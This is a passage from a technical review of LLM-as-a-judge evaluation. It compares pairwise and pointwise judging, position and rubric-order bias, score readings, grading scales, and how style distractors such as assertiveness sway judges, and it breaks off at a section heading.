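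Reweighting to correct for position bias helped most when the bias was large. On SummEval, FlanT5-11B chose the first summary in only 13% to 26% of comparisons, depending on the prompt and the quality judged. Reweighting raised its share of correct comparisons from 61.6% to 66.2% for coherence and from 70.3% to 76.7% for consistency. FlanT5-3B, which chose the first summary 37% to 47% of the time, gained at most 1.2 points. Reweighting also raised FlanT5-11B's correlation with human ratings of how well replies continued a conversation from 0.42 to 0.60.

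The rankings behind that correlation already included every pair in both orders. Liusie and colleagues explain the gain with an extreme case. A judge that always picks the first answer gives every answer the same number of wins, so the ranking contains no information. Reweighting recovers the smaller differences in the judge's probabilities.

A single value of a can only correct a lean that most pairs share, so it can't help if position favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. Averaging the two orders handles each pair separately. A researcher also has to estimate a again for each prompt. When Liusie and colleagues changed the wording slightly, Llama-2-7B went from picking the first summary in 17% of consistency comparisons to picking it in 56%. Once a is known, though, reweighting needs one call per pair, while averaging needs two. Both methods work best with the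 model's probabilities.

### Position or label?

An ordinary swap can't show whether a judge favours the first position or the letter A, because the answer that moves to first place usually gets that letter too. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two effects by also swapping the labels while leaving the answers in place. It then looks for a function that corrects the judge's probabilities. The function must make the verdicts agree across the different arrangements while keeping the probabilities in the same order from lowest to highest. An extra term stops it from setting every probability to 50%, which would make the verdicts consistent but uninformative.

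CalibraEval needs no human labels either, and it helped weak judges most. On MT-Bench, excluding human ties, it raised Llama-3-8B's agreement with human preferences from 67.1% to 70.6% and Qwen-14B's from 65.6% to 68.6%. ChatGPT's rose only from 72.7% to 73.0%. GPT-4o's verdicts were already consistent, with an average kappa of 0.78 across the arrangements on three datasets, and CalibraEval barely changed this. A simpler method, which divides each label's probability by the judge's average probability for that label, did as well as CalibraEval for Llama-3-8B on MT-Bench but didn't help Qwen-14B there.

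Both position and label seem to matter. On RewardBench, correcting for the label alone left ChatGPT's accuracy at 65.3%, correcting for position alone raised it to 66.0%, and correcting for both raised it to 67.1%.

Telling the judge to ignore the order takes less compute but is unreliable. When Li and colleagues added an instruction to avoid position bias and disregard length and labels, average kappa across the arrangements fell from 0.41 to 0.35 for ChatGPT and from 0.29 to 0.16 for Qwen-14B, and almost didn't change for GPT-4o.

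### Flip rates in 2026

The best recent figures come from Norman, Rivera and Hughes's *Reliability without Validity* (2026). In March and April 2026, they measured flip rates for 17 judges on MT-Bench and on 350 JudgeBench pairs, each with one objectively correct answer. They also ran each prompt three to five times and reported how often a run matched the majority verdict. Doubling the share that didn't match gives a rough estimate of how often two runs in the same order would disagree. The table compares this estimate with the flip rate.

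| Judge | MT-Bench: repeat / swap | JudgeBench: repeat / swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% / 4% | 2% / 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% / 4% | 3% / 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% / 8% | 13% / 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% / 13% | 12% / 38% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1% / 19% | 3% / 37% |
| Average of 17 judges | 6% / 10% | 10% / 17% |

Swapping the answers changed few more of Claude Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts than repeating the prompt would, so order itself had little effect. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when the prompt was repeated, but swapping the answers changed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench. Repeating a prompt therefore can't show whether a judge is free of position bias. Norman and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning or kept it very short, so the figures may differ for judges that reason at length.

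The study's figures for lean are harder to interpret. Lean can't exceed half the flip rate, but the study reports a lean of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189 for Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench. The prompt allowed ties, and counting a tie as a loss for the first answer would make even an unbiased judge appear to lean.

Small models change their verdict much more often when the order of the answers is swapped. Shaik and colleagues tested four judges with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which changed their verdict on 17% to 38% of MT-Bench pairs and 32% to 50% of JudgeBench pairs. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges which of two answers had more of a given attribute, such as clarity. The two smallest, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, chose the second answer about 80% of the time.

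The higher flip rates on JudgeBench fit the idea that position matters most when the judge has only a weak preference. A weak preference doesn't always mean the answers are close in quality, since each JudgeBench pair has one right answer and one wrong one. More direct evidence comes from Shi and colleagues (2025), who found that the quality gap between two answers strongly affects position bias, while the difference in length doesn't. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) cites this result.

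A flip also suggests that the verdict may be wrong. In the experiment by Shaik and colleagues, judges picked the right answer in 60% to 69% of pairs that didn't flip, but only 47% to 51% of pairs that did. Shaik and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict flips from a model's internal activity just before its first verdict. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, the classifier ranked the flipping pair as riskier 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. Evaluators could use it to limit the second call to risky pairs, though the study didn't measure the savings, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

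The position a judge favours can vary even for the same model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used SummEval, GPT-4o-mini chose the second summary in both orders for 273 pairs and the first in both orders for only 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions with the same judge. The model in *JEV versus LLMs* slightly favoured the second statement in one study and had almost no preference in another, although its flip rate was nearly the same in both. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertisements, most of the eight judges favoured the second version, but Llama-4-Maverick favoured the first and GPT-5.4 had no clear preference. A position preference measured on one task therefore shouldn't be used to correct verdicts on another.

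### Shuffled lists

A list of 25 items has too many possible orders to test them all, so researchers shuffle it several times and compare the resulting rankings. Bito and colleagues shuffled each list of films or books 20 times. They compared whole rankings mainly by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With lists of 25 items, average τ was between 0.58 and 0.70 for three small open models, so the rankings from two shuffles of the same list disagreed on the order of 15% to 21% of pairs on average.

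They also measured how much the preference between two items depended on their positions in the prompt. They divided each prompt into a beginning, middle and end, and calculated how often one item ranked above the other for each combination of positions. The highest rate exceeded the lowest by 0.39 to 0.54 on average. This probably overstates the effect of position, because 20 shuffles spread over nine combinations leave only about two rankings for each, and the other items in the list moved too.

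Averaging the rankings from three shuffles raised τ to between 0.72 and 0.80. Repeatedly asking for the best item, removing it and reshuffling the rest raised τ to between 0.76 and 0.83, but took 25 calls per list. A third method estimated how position affected the model's choices and corrected for it. In the film rankings tested, this evened out how often items from each position reached the top five and put more relevant items there, but τ fell below 0.13. As with pairs, removing the average position bias doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts.

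Training can reduce the problem without extra calls. Qiao, Huang and colleagues note in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) that relevant passages usually appear near the top of the list in common search training data, so a model can learn to favour those positions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on lists that put each passage in many positions. They also gave less weight to moves from one position to another that an earlier model made too often.

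When the researchers moved the relevant passage from position 1 to position 20, the new model's performance stayed nearly constant, while that of earlier models dropped. Shuffling the search results lowered its average NDCG@10 from 0.524 to 0.520, while a similar model without this training fell from 0.516 to 0.498. But the new model did worse than some earlier models when the relevant passage was among the first three or four. A bias towards early positions can help in ordinary search, where good results tend to be near the top.

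The labels in Qiao and colleagues' study are for the relevance of search results, so their figures, like the results for films and books, don't measure agreement with humans who rate answers.

### The order of score options in a rubric

A pointwise judge sees only one answer, so answer order can't affect its verdict. But many pointwise prompts include a rubric that lists and describes each possible score, and Xu and colleagues found that the order of this list affects the result. They used ten orders of a five-point rubric, arranged so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by position would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B chose the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each of them close to 20% of the time.

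They then compared averaging scores from ten different orders with averaging ten scores from the usual order, 1 to 5. Varying the order significantly raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never significantly lowered it. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation rose by 0.083 on SummEval and 0.075 on HANNA. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the total gain, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

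The order of the criteria matters too. In one prompt that listed several qualities to score separately, moving a quality up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points out of 5. So a pointwise judge can have position effects even without a list of score options, although a prompt for a single score from 1 to 10 avoids both problems.

Xu and colleagues also found that the top-ranked answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts when they averaged scores over the ten rubric orders instead of using the usual order. Some of these changes may just be broken ties, because averages tie less often than whole-number scores.

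### Could position effects explain comparison's advantage?

Position bias generally makes pairwise comparison less accurate, so it can't explain why comparison often agrees with people better than scoring does. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, the judge is right only half the time when position decides the verdict. It would do better on those pairs by following its own preference, as long as that preference is right more than half the time.

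Position bias can inflate a judge's measured accuracy when a dataset puts the preferred answer in one position more often than the other. Norman and colleagues warn that one standard way of loading RewardBench puts the preferred answer first in every pair, which would help a judge that favors the first position. They randomized the order to prevent this.

We can estimate how much position bias reduces agreement. In an experiment by Shaik and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge flipped its verdict on 37% of JudgeBench pairs. If a perfect correction raised accuracy on those pairs from 50% to the 60–69% found on stable pairs, overall accuracy would rise by 4 to 7 points. The true gain would probably be smaller, since the pairs that flip tend to be harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 3.5% of MT-Bench pairs, so even getting all of those right would add less than two points.

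Judging each pair in both orders could still give comparison an unfair advantage over pointwise scoring, because it produces two verdicts from different prompts. The rubric experiment shows that a pointwise judge can also benefit from varied prompts, so a fair test would give it at least two rubric orders. Without correction, position bias reduces the measured advantage of comparison. FlanT5-11B's comparisons agreed with human ratings much better than its plain scores did, even though it chose the second summary about four times out of five.

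## Experiments that change how scores are read and used

Studies that find an advantage for pairwise judging often use only the pointwise judge's most likely score, which leaves many ties. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the advantage remains when the probability-weighted mean of the possible scores is used instead.

### Taking the mean of the possible scores

Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 9. For the first answer, it gives a probability of 10% to a 7, 60% to an 8 and 30% to a 9. For the second, it gives 30% to a 7, 60% to an 8 and 10% to a 9. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the means are 8.2 and 7.8, so comparing means ranks the first answer higher.

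Wang and colleagues tested both readings on GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every format used two calls per pair, one for each answer if the judge saw them separately, or one for each order if it saw them together. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy when it judged without writing an explanation, with half credit for ties. For the two formats that show both answers, "mean" also includes averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders.

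| Format | RewardBench: likeliest / mean | MT-Bench: likeliest / mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 84.0% / 88.0% | 80.5% / 83.2% |
| Joint scoring | 87.4% / 87.6% | 86.5% / 86.8% |
| Pairwise | 89.7% / 90.5% | 85.6% / 85.9% |

Using the mean cuts the pairwise lead from 5.7 points to 2.5 on RewardBench and from 5.1 to 2.7 on MT-Bench. About half of the lead therefore came from how the researchers read the scores.

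Ties account for almost all of the pointwise improvement. A tie earns half a point, so the mean gains accuracy whenever it picks the right answer in more than half of the tied pairs:

gain = share of pairs that tie × (accuracy of the mean on those pairs − ½)

On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean score picked the right answer in 72% of those ties. If a tie counts as half correct, using the mean should raise accuracy by 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points. The actual gain was 4.0 points. The same calculation works for the other dataset and for a weaker judge.

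| Judge and dataset | Pairs that tie | Mean is right on ties | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 17% | 72% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 21% | 62% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 35% | 69% | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 45% | 71% | 9.5 | 9.6 |

On pairs that didn't tie, the two readings were almost equally accurate. Rounding each mean to a whole number brought most of the ties back, and GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 88.0% to 85.2%. A small further gain came from marking down answers when the judge gave some probability to a much lower score. This raised accuracy on RewardBench by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, but made almost no difference on MT-Bench.

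The remaining pairwise lead varies across the parts of RewardBench. With the mean, GPT-4o's pairwise judging is 5.6 points ahead on reasoning problems, 4.0 ahead on ordinary chat and 1.1 ahead on safety, but 0.4 behind on chat with trick cases. Many of the reasoning problems pair correct code with a buggy version, so a judge that sees both can compare them to find the line where they differ. Seeing both responses together could explain the lead on reasoning problems, which coarse scores don't explain.

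Joint scoring, where the judge sees the answers together and scores each one, tests the effect of shared context more directly. On MT-Bench, it was 3.6 points more accurate than separate scoring and about as accurate as pairwise judging. Shared context could therefore explain pairwise judging's whole lead over separate scoring on that dataset. On RewardBench, joint scoring did no better than separate scoring overall. It gained 3.5 points on ordinary chat and 4.4 on reasoning but lost 9.0 on the trick cases. Pairwise verdicts didn't have this weakness, and the experiment doesn't show why.

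The pairwise and pointwise prompts also contained different instructions, as did the MT-Bench prompts they were based on, so even the remaining 2.5 points may not be entirely due to the format.

### Small judges and written reasoning

For the small judges, separate scores were more accurate than pairwise verdicts. The table compares the formats using the mean. Each figure is from the better of two conditions, with or without a short explanation before the verdict.

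| Judge | RewardBench: pointwise / pairwise | MT-Bench: pointwise / pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% / 90.5% | 83.6% / 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% / 74.2% | 81.5% / 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% / 63.9% | 74.0% / 73.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% / 69.7% | 81.6% / 75.4% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that only a strong judge can make good use of the second answer. Most of the results fit that, but Mistral-7B is an exception on MT-Bench, where its joint scores reached 80.4%, about six points above its separate scores and seven above its pairwise verdicts. It could evidently use the second answer but had trouble giving a single verdict on the pair.

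These results seem to contradict those of Liusie and colleagues, whose small judges did much better with comparison than with scoring. That gap came partly from a weak scoring method, but the larger FlanT5 models still did better with comparison under an improved one. Model size alone therefore doesn't determine which format is better.

Asking for an explanation first made the small judges' separate scores worse. With the mean score, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 6.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.3 for Mistral-7B and 10.6 for Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically for judging. GPT-4o lost only 0.6 points. With the most likely score, the small judges lost between 1.7 and 2.6 points, and GPT-4o gained 1.1.

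The explanation hurts the mean more because it narrows the score distribution. Once the judge has written that an answer is accurate but shallow, it may give nearly all the probability to one score. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the distribution fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. The mean is then close to the most likely score, and the distribution no longer contains the information that could break ties.

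On RewardBench, the small judges' pairwise verdicts were less accurate without an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 68.6%, and Prometheus-2-7B's from 69.7% to 48.8%. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B scored 33.4% without an explanation, far worse than guessing, so the model probably failed to follow the prompt. GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts were more accurate without an explanation on RewardBench (90.5% against 88.6%) but less accurate on MT-Bench (85.9% against 87.3%).

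A comparison of formats can therefore favour either one by requiring or forbidding explanations. The experiment used only one explanation prompt for each format, and none of the judges was trained to reason at length. A judge with that training might make fewer mistakes while still giving almost all the probability to one score. Averaging several independent runs could restore some of the spread across scores, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

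### Combining the two orders before choosing a winner

Pairwise judging also loses information under the usual rule, which records a tie when swapping the order of the two responses changes the winner. Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders before choosing a winner keeps more of that information.

When Llama-3.1-8B judged with written explanations and a tie option, this method raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. All of the gain comes from pairs where the verdicts conflict, because the two methods can differ only on those pairs. When position changed the winner, the judge's preference was usually stronger in the order where it picked the better answer.

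This correction can remove the gap between formats. With explanations, Llama-3.1-8B reached 69.6% on RewardBench when each response's likeliest score was used, 13 points above its pairwise verdicts under the usual rule. Using the mean score and averaging the pairwise verdicts over both orders made the formats about equal, at 72.7% for separate scores and 73.1% for pairwise verdicts. GPT-4o gave few conflicting verdicts, so combining the orders first added at most one point on RewardBench.

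Choosing a winner in every conflict makes the result a worse measure of confidence. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's squared error on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265, because some of the winners chosen with full confidence were wrong. Reporting the average preference as a number between 0 and 1 lowered the error to 0.222, with the same accuracy.

### Finer scales and signals from inside the model

Using a finer scale to avoid ties doesn't require the judge's probabilities, but it had mixed results when Wang and colleagues replaced the scale of 1 to 9 with one of 1 to 99. On RewardBench, ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose from 17% to 20% of pairs, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Ties fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, but its accuracy barely changed.

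On the 99-point scale, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 3.6% on MT-Bench, compared with 0.2% for the numbers next to them. The most likely score is therefore usually one of a few round numbers, but the rounded mean can fall between them. With GPT-4o, the rounded mean tied on 3% of the RewardBench pairs on this scale, down from 16% on the nine-point scale, and its accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5%.

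The unrounded mean did slightly worse on the longer scale, at 86.7% instead of 88.0%. This may be partly because OpenAI's API returned only the 20 most likely tokens, which left out about a tenth of GPT-4o's probability. Adding more options to pairwise verdicts didn't help either. Llama-3.1-8B reached 74.2% on RewardBench when it had to name a winner, 73.2% when it could call a tie, and 70.0% when it also had to say whether the winner was slightly or much better.

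The grading scale can also affect how closely a judge's scores match people's in absolute terms. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items from six datasets on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They compared the students' average score with the models' average using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical. Unlike a rank correlation, it falls if one side scores consistently higher.

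| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |

Li and colleagues recommend a scale of 0 to 5, but its overall advantage over 0 to 100 is small, and the best scale varies by dataset. Each dataset contributed only 25 items, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tests the range of numbers rather than the number of steps. Its clearest result is that agreement is much higher overall than on summaries or chatbot answers. The overall figure includes easier tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

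The scale also changed individual models' scores on open-ended tasks. With all scores converted to a common range, agreement between a model's scores on different scales averaged 0.949 for toxicity but only 0.740 for MT-Bench. Random sampling could explain part of the lower figure, because the models ran at temperature 1.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, show how common ties can be and how much a judge's scores can vary when it rates the same answer repeatedly. They had 12 judges score pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times per answer at temperature 0.7. A single score matched the most common score for that answer 70% to 80% of the time for the most consistent judges, and 40% to 50% for the least consistent. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama-3 70B gave the higher score to the answer GPT-4 preferred in 50.1% of pairs,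 tied on 42.5% and gave it the lower score in 7.4%. Its measured agreement with GPT-4 could therefore be 50%, 71% or 93%, depending on whether a tie counts as zero, half a point or a full point.

Switching to a scale of 1 to 10 reduced Llama's ties to 27.1%. Correct verdicts rose by 11.1 points and wrong ones by 4.3, so the longer scale resolved more ties correctly than incorrectly. The result was better than Llama-3.1-8B's with the 99-point scale, which suggests that adding a few steps to a scale helps, but adding dozens does not. Godfrey and colleagues found a similar pattern with search results.

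Girrbach and colleagues then tried three ways to get a finer score from inside the model:

- The probability-weighted mean of the possible scores.
- The probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the answer is good.
- A linear probe, which is a simple formula trained to predict quality from the model's internal activity just before it gives a score.

The first two methods matched or beat ordinary scores from 1 to 10, raising average accuracy across several sets of paired answers by up to five points. The baseline broke ties at random, which on average equals half credit. Probes worked even for some models whose output probabilities were a poor guide to quality, including Prometheus-2-7B, which failed with both of the other methods because it didn't follow their prompts. Unlike the other methods, a probe requires training data and access to the model's activations, so its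 results reflect more than a better reading of the same scores.

The best method also depends on what the scores are for. The probability of "yes" was usually close to 0 or 1. It could still order two answers but correlated poorly with graded quality scores. The weighted mean and ordinary scores from 1 to 10 correlated best with those, averaging near 0.6 for the strongest judges. Some test sets used GPT-4's labels instead of people's, and the experiments didn't include pairwise prompts. The results therefore support using finer pointwise scores but don't show how much of the pairwise lead remains with them.

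### Ordering papers and placing them against a threshold

A judge can rank items well but score them too high or too low. Suppose people score four papers 3, 5, 7 and 8 and accept those with at least 6. If the judge scores them 7, 7.5, 8 and 9, it ranks them in the same order as people do, but accepts all four at that threshold. Raising the judge's threshold to 7.75 corrects both mistakes without changing its scores.

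In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) compared direct scoring with pairwise comparison on 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They chose the papers to cover the full range of reviewers' scores. GPT-4o-mini read only the titles and abstracts. For direct scoring, it rated each paper from 1 to 10. For pairwise comparison, it judged 1,160 randomly chosen pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. They then rescaled these ratings to run from 1 to 10.

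The two formats ordered the papers about equally well, with correlations of 0.422 for direct scores and 0.410 for Elo. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.127 to 0.151, so either format could still have a moderate advantage. But with a threshold of 6, direct scoring identified only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo identified 66.4%. Direct scoring had put 97% of the papers between 6 and 8.

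The researchers repeated the experiment with all 11,513 scored submissions. For direct scoring, they averaged three runs. They then set a separate threshold for each format so that it rejected about the same share of papers as the reviewers did.

| Result on the full set | Direct scoring | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with reviewers' scores | 0.204 | 0.142 |
| Below-threshold papers caught, threshold of 6 | 0.5% | 61.4% |
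| Kappa, threshold of 6 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Below-threshold papers caught, matched rejection rate | 66.9% | 62.7% |
| Kappa, matched rejection rate | 0.112 | 0.079 |
| Calls per paper | 3 | 12.5 |

After matching, direct scoring was ahead of Elo by 0.032 in kappa, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.058. Matching did not change the order of the papers, so Elo's earlier advantage came from where its scores fell. This was partly a result of the stretching, because setting the lowest rating to 1 and the highest to 10 puts typical papers near the middle of the scale, even if the comparisons are poor.

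However, the matching assumes that the conference already knows how many papers it should reject, which in practice it would have to estimate, perhaps from earlier years. It also corrects only one threshold, so a direct score of 7 still isn't equivalent to a reviewer's 7, and a different decision would need another correction. Because averages of three whole-number scores can take only a limited set of values, the closest direct scoring could get to the true rejection rate of 59.5% was 62.4%.

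Elo might also do better if the ratings came from a model that fits all the comparisons at once, which should make them steadier. Huang and Zhou updated the ratings after each result, so their ratings depend on the order of the updates. When they increased the average number of comparisons per paper from 15 to 25, the new ratings correlated at only 0.811 with the old ones, and agreement with reviewers hardly improved.

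The smaller sample allows a fairer comparison because both methods used five calls per paper, with each Elo call covering two papers. Averaging five direct scores gave a correlation of 0.482, compared with 0.410 for Elo. With matched rejection rates, kappa was 0.296 for direct scoring and 0.225 for Elo. With the original threshold of 6, kappa for direct scoring stayed near 0.05 even after averaging, because averaging reduces random error but can't correct scores that are consistently too high.

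Huang and Zhou also tried joint scoring, with five papers in each prompt. This spread the scores out, with 68% between 6 and 8 instead of 97%. But the correlation with reviewers was 0.388, no better than for direct scoring. Scoring the papers together seems to have improved where the scores fell on the scale, but not the order of the papers.

These results come from a weak judge that saw little of each paper. Two other models ranked the papers even less accurately. With Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation was close to zero for both direct scoring (−0.004) and Elo (0.042). With gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.194 for direct scoring and 0.035 for Elo. Neither format was accurate enough to make decisions alone. On the full set, rejecting every paper would have been right 59.5% of the time, compared with 57.7% for direct scoring after matching. The reviewers scored papers instead of comparing them, so the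 labels may favour direct scoring.

Agreement also depended heavily on the sample. With a threshold of 6, Elo's kappa was 0.267 on the 232 papers and 0.076 on the full set, although about 40% of papers in both had reviewer scores at or above the threshold. The smaller sample had many very good and very bad papers, while most of the full set fell between 5 and 7. A benchmark with an even spread of quality can therefore make a judge look more useful than it would be on ordinary submissions.

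### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers often generate several answers to a prompt and use a judge to pick one. For this, placement doesn't matter, but the order of the answers to the same prompt does. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the benefit as the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

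Each quality is an average over prompts. If random picks average 0.74, the best answers 0.90 and the judge's picks 0.78, recovery is 25%.

The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each, all from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, but recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

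Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the labels, which inflated the pooled correlation. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score.

Landesberg then tested pairwise judging on 7,000 pairs. It reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but the labels ranked one answer higher, pairwise verdicts matched the labels 78.5% of the time. The judge could distinguish many answers that it had given the same score, much as the probabilities did for GPT-4o. But this experiment used only the written scores, so it doesn't show how much the probability-weighted mean would have recovered.

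The advantage disappeared when the judge had to choose among four answers. In a test with 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% after comparing every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini and 100 prompts, the figures were 26.2% and 12.3%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens, even though the judge saw each of the six pairs in only one order. Correcting for position bias requires both orders.

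These tests are too small to show which format recovers more. In the main test, which had 5,000 prompts, the 95% interval for recovery was about 2 points either way. If recovery varied as much from prompt to prompt in the small tests, the interval would be about 16 points either way with 100 prompts and 25 with 40. Both differences between the formats are smaller than those margins. GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% in the small test and 21.0% in the main one, which chance doesn't easily explain, so the two tests may have differed in some other way. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, comparison recovered 51.3% and separate scoring 20.7%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons.

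Averaging repeated scores can also help. On 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores for each answer, which cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Scoring every answer once and rescoring only the top two when their scores were close reached 51.0% accuracy, with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Recalibration, which improved direct scoring on the conference papers, doesn't help here because it changes the scores but not their order. When Landesberg applied an order-preserving correction to five judges' scores, their overall correlations with the labels rose by about 23% on average, but recovery didn't improve.

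These figures may not measure agreement with people. The main dataset's reference labels range from 0 to 1, and the paper doesn't state that people produced them. GPT-5 produced the labels in a public sample from Landesberg's earlier work on the same kind of data. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) used that sample to argue that LLM judges are more reliable for comparing answers than for measuring their quality.

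In this reanalysis, Sood compared the separate scores that GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave the two answers in each pair, rather than using pairwise prompts. Across 480 answers, the scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with the labels, and 61% of the scores were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the two scores in a pair differed, the better answer had the higher score 73.6% of the time.

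The second figure looks better partly because it leaves out ties. With half credit for ties, accuracy was 64.1%. If scores and labels were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.39 would imply that about 63% of pairs were in the right order. The two results therefore express roughly the same agreement in different units, and turning scores into comparisons didn't improve the judge.

Sood reports that the judge was 84.6% accurate on 26 untied pairs of answers to the same prompt. In 18 of those pairs, one answer came from a model told to be unhelpful. The judge got all 18 of these right, and four of the other eight.

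## Experiments with misleading style and planted flaws

Comparing two answers reveals differences that separate scores can miss, but some of those differences have nothing to do with quality. One answer may sound more confident, run longer or flatter the user. Such a feature is a distractor if it is irrelevant to the stated criterion but may still sway the judge. To measure its effect, researchers keep an answer's quality fixed, or lower it by a known amount, then add the distractor and check whether the verdict changes.

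### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi and colleagues tested four open judges from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 billion or more. The distractors were an assertive tone, wordiness, and flattery. For pairwise judging, they allowed ties and combined the judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses. For pointwise judging, they took the probability-weighted mean of the scores from 1 to 7.

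In the first experiment, each judge gave a baseline verdict on pairs of MT-Bench answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to include a distractor, with instructions to leave the facts and any errors unchanged. If the judge then preferred the rewritten answer, the researchers counted this as a flip.

The second experiment used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check, such as a required keyword. The judge had to assess only whether an answer followed the rules. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then a version that contained a distractor but was meant to follow the rules equally well, so the right verdict was a tie.

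| Judge | Flips on MT-Bench: pointwise / pairwise | Ties on matched answers: pointwise / pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% / 32.8% | 84.6% / 2.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% / 37.8% | 93.2% / 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% / 38.0% | 86.5% / 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% / 32.3% | 88.0% / 7.3% |

Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases and pointwise verdicts in about 9%. The large judges were no more stable than the small ones.

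GPT-4 also wrote answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules, and made these flawed answers more assertive but left the good answer unchanged. Without the assertive tone, the two large judges could identify the better answer with both pairwise and pointwise prompts, especially when the other answer broke several rules. With the tone added, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply when the flawed answer broke one or two rules, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same. This is the study's best evidence for pointwise scoring, because it measures whether the judge's verdict is correct, not just whether the verdict changes.

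Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six MT-Bench models by Elo, made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, and ranked the models again. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, those three models rose sharply under pairwise judging but moved less under pointwise judging. A developer could therefore raise a model's place on a pairwise leaderboard by making its answers more assertive.

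### Robust scores or blunt ones?

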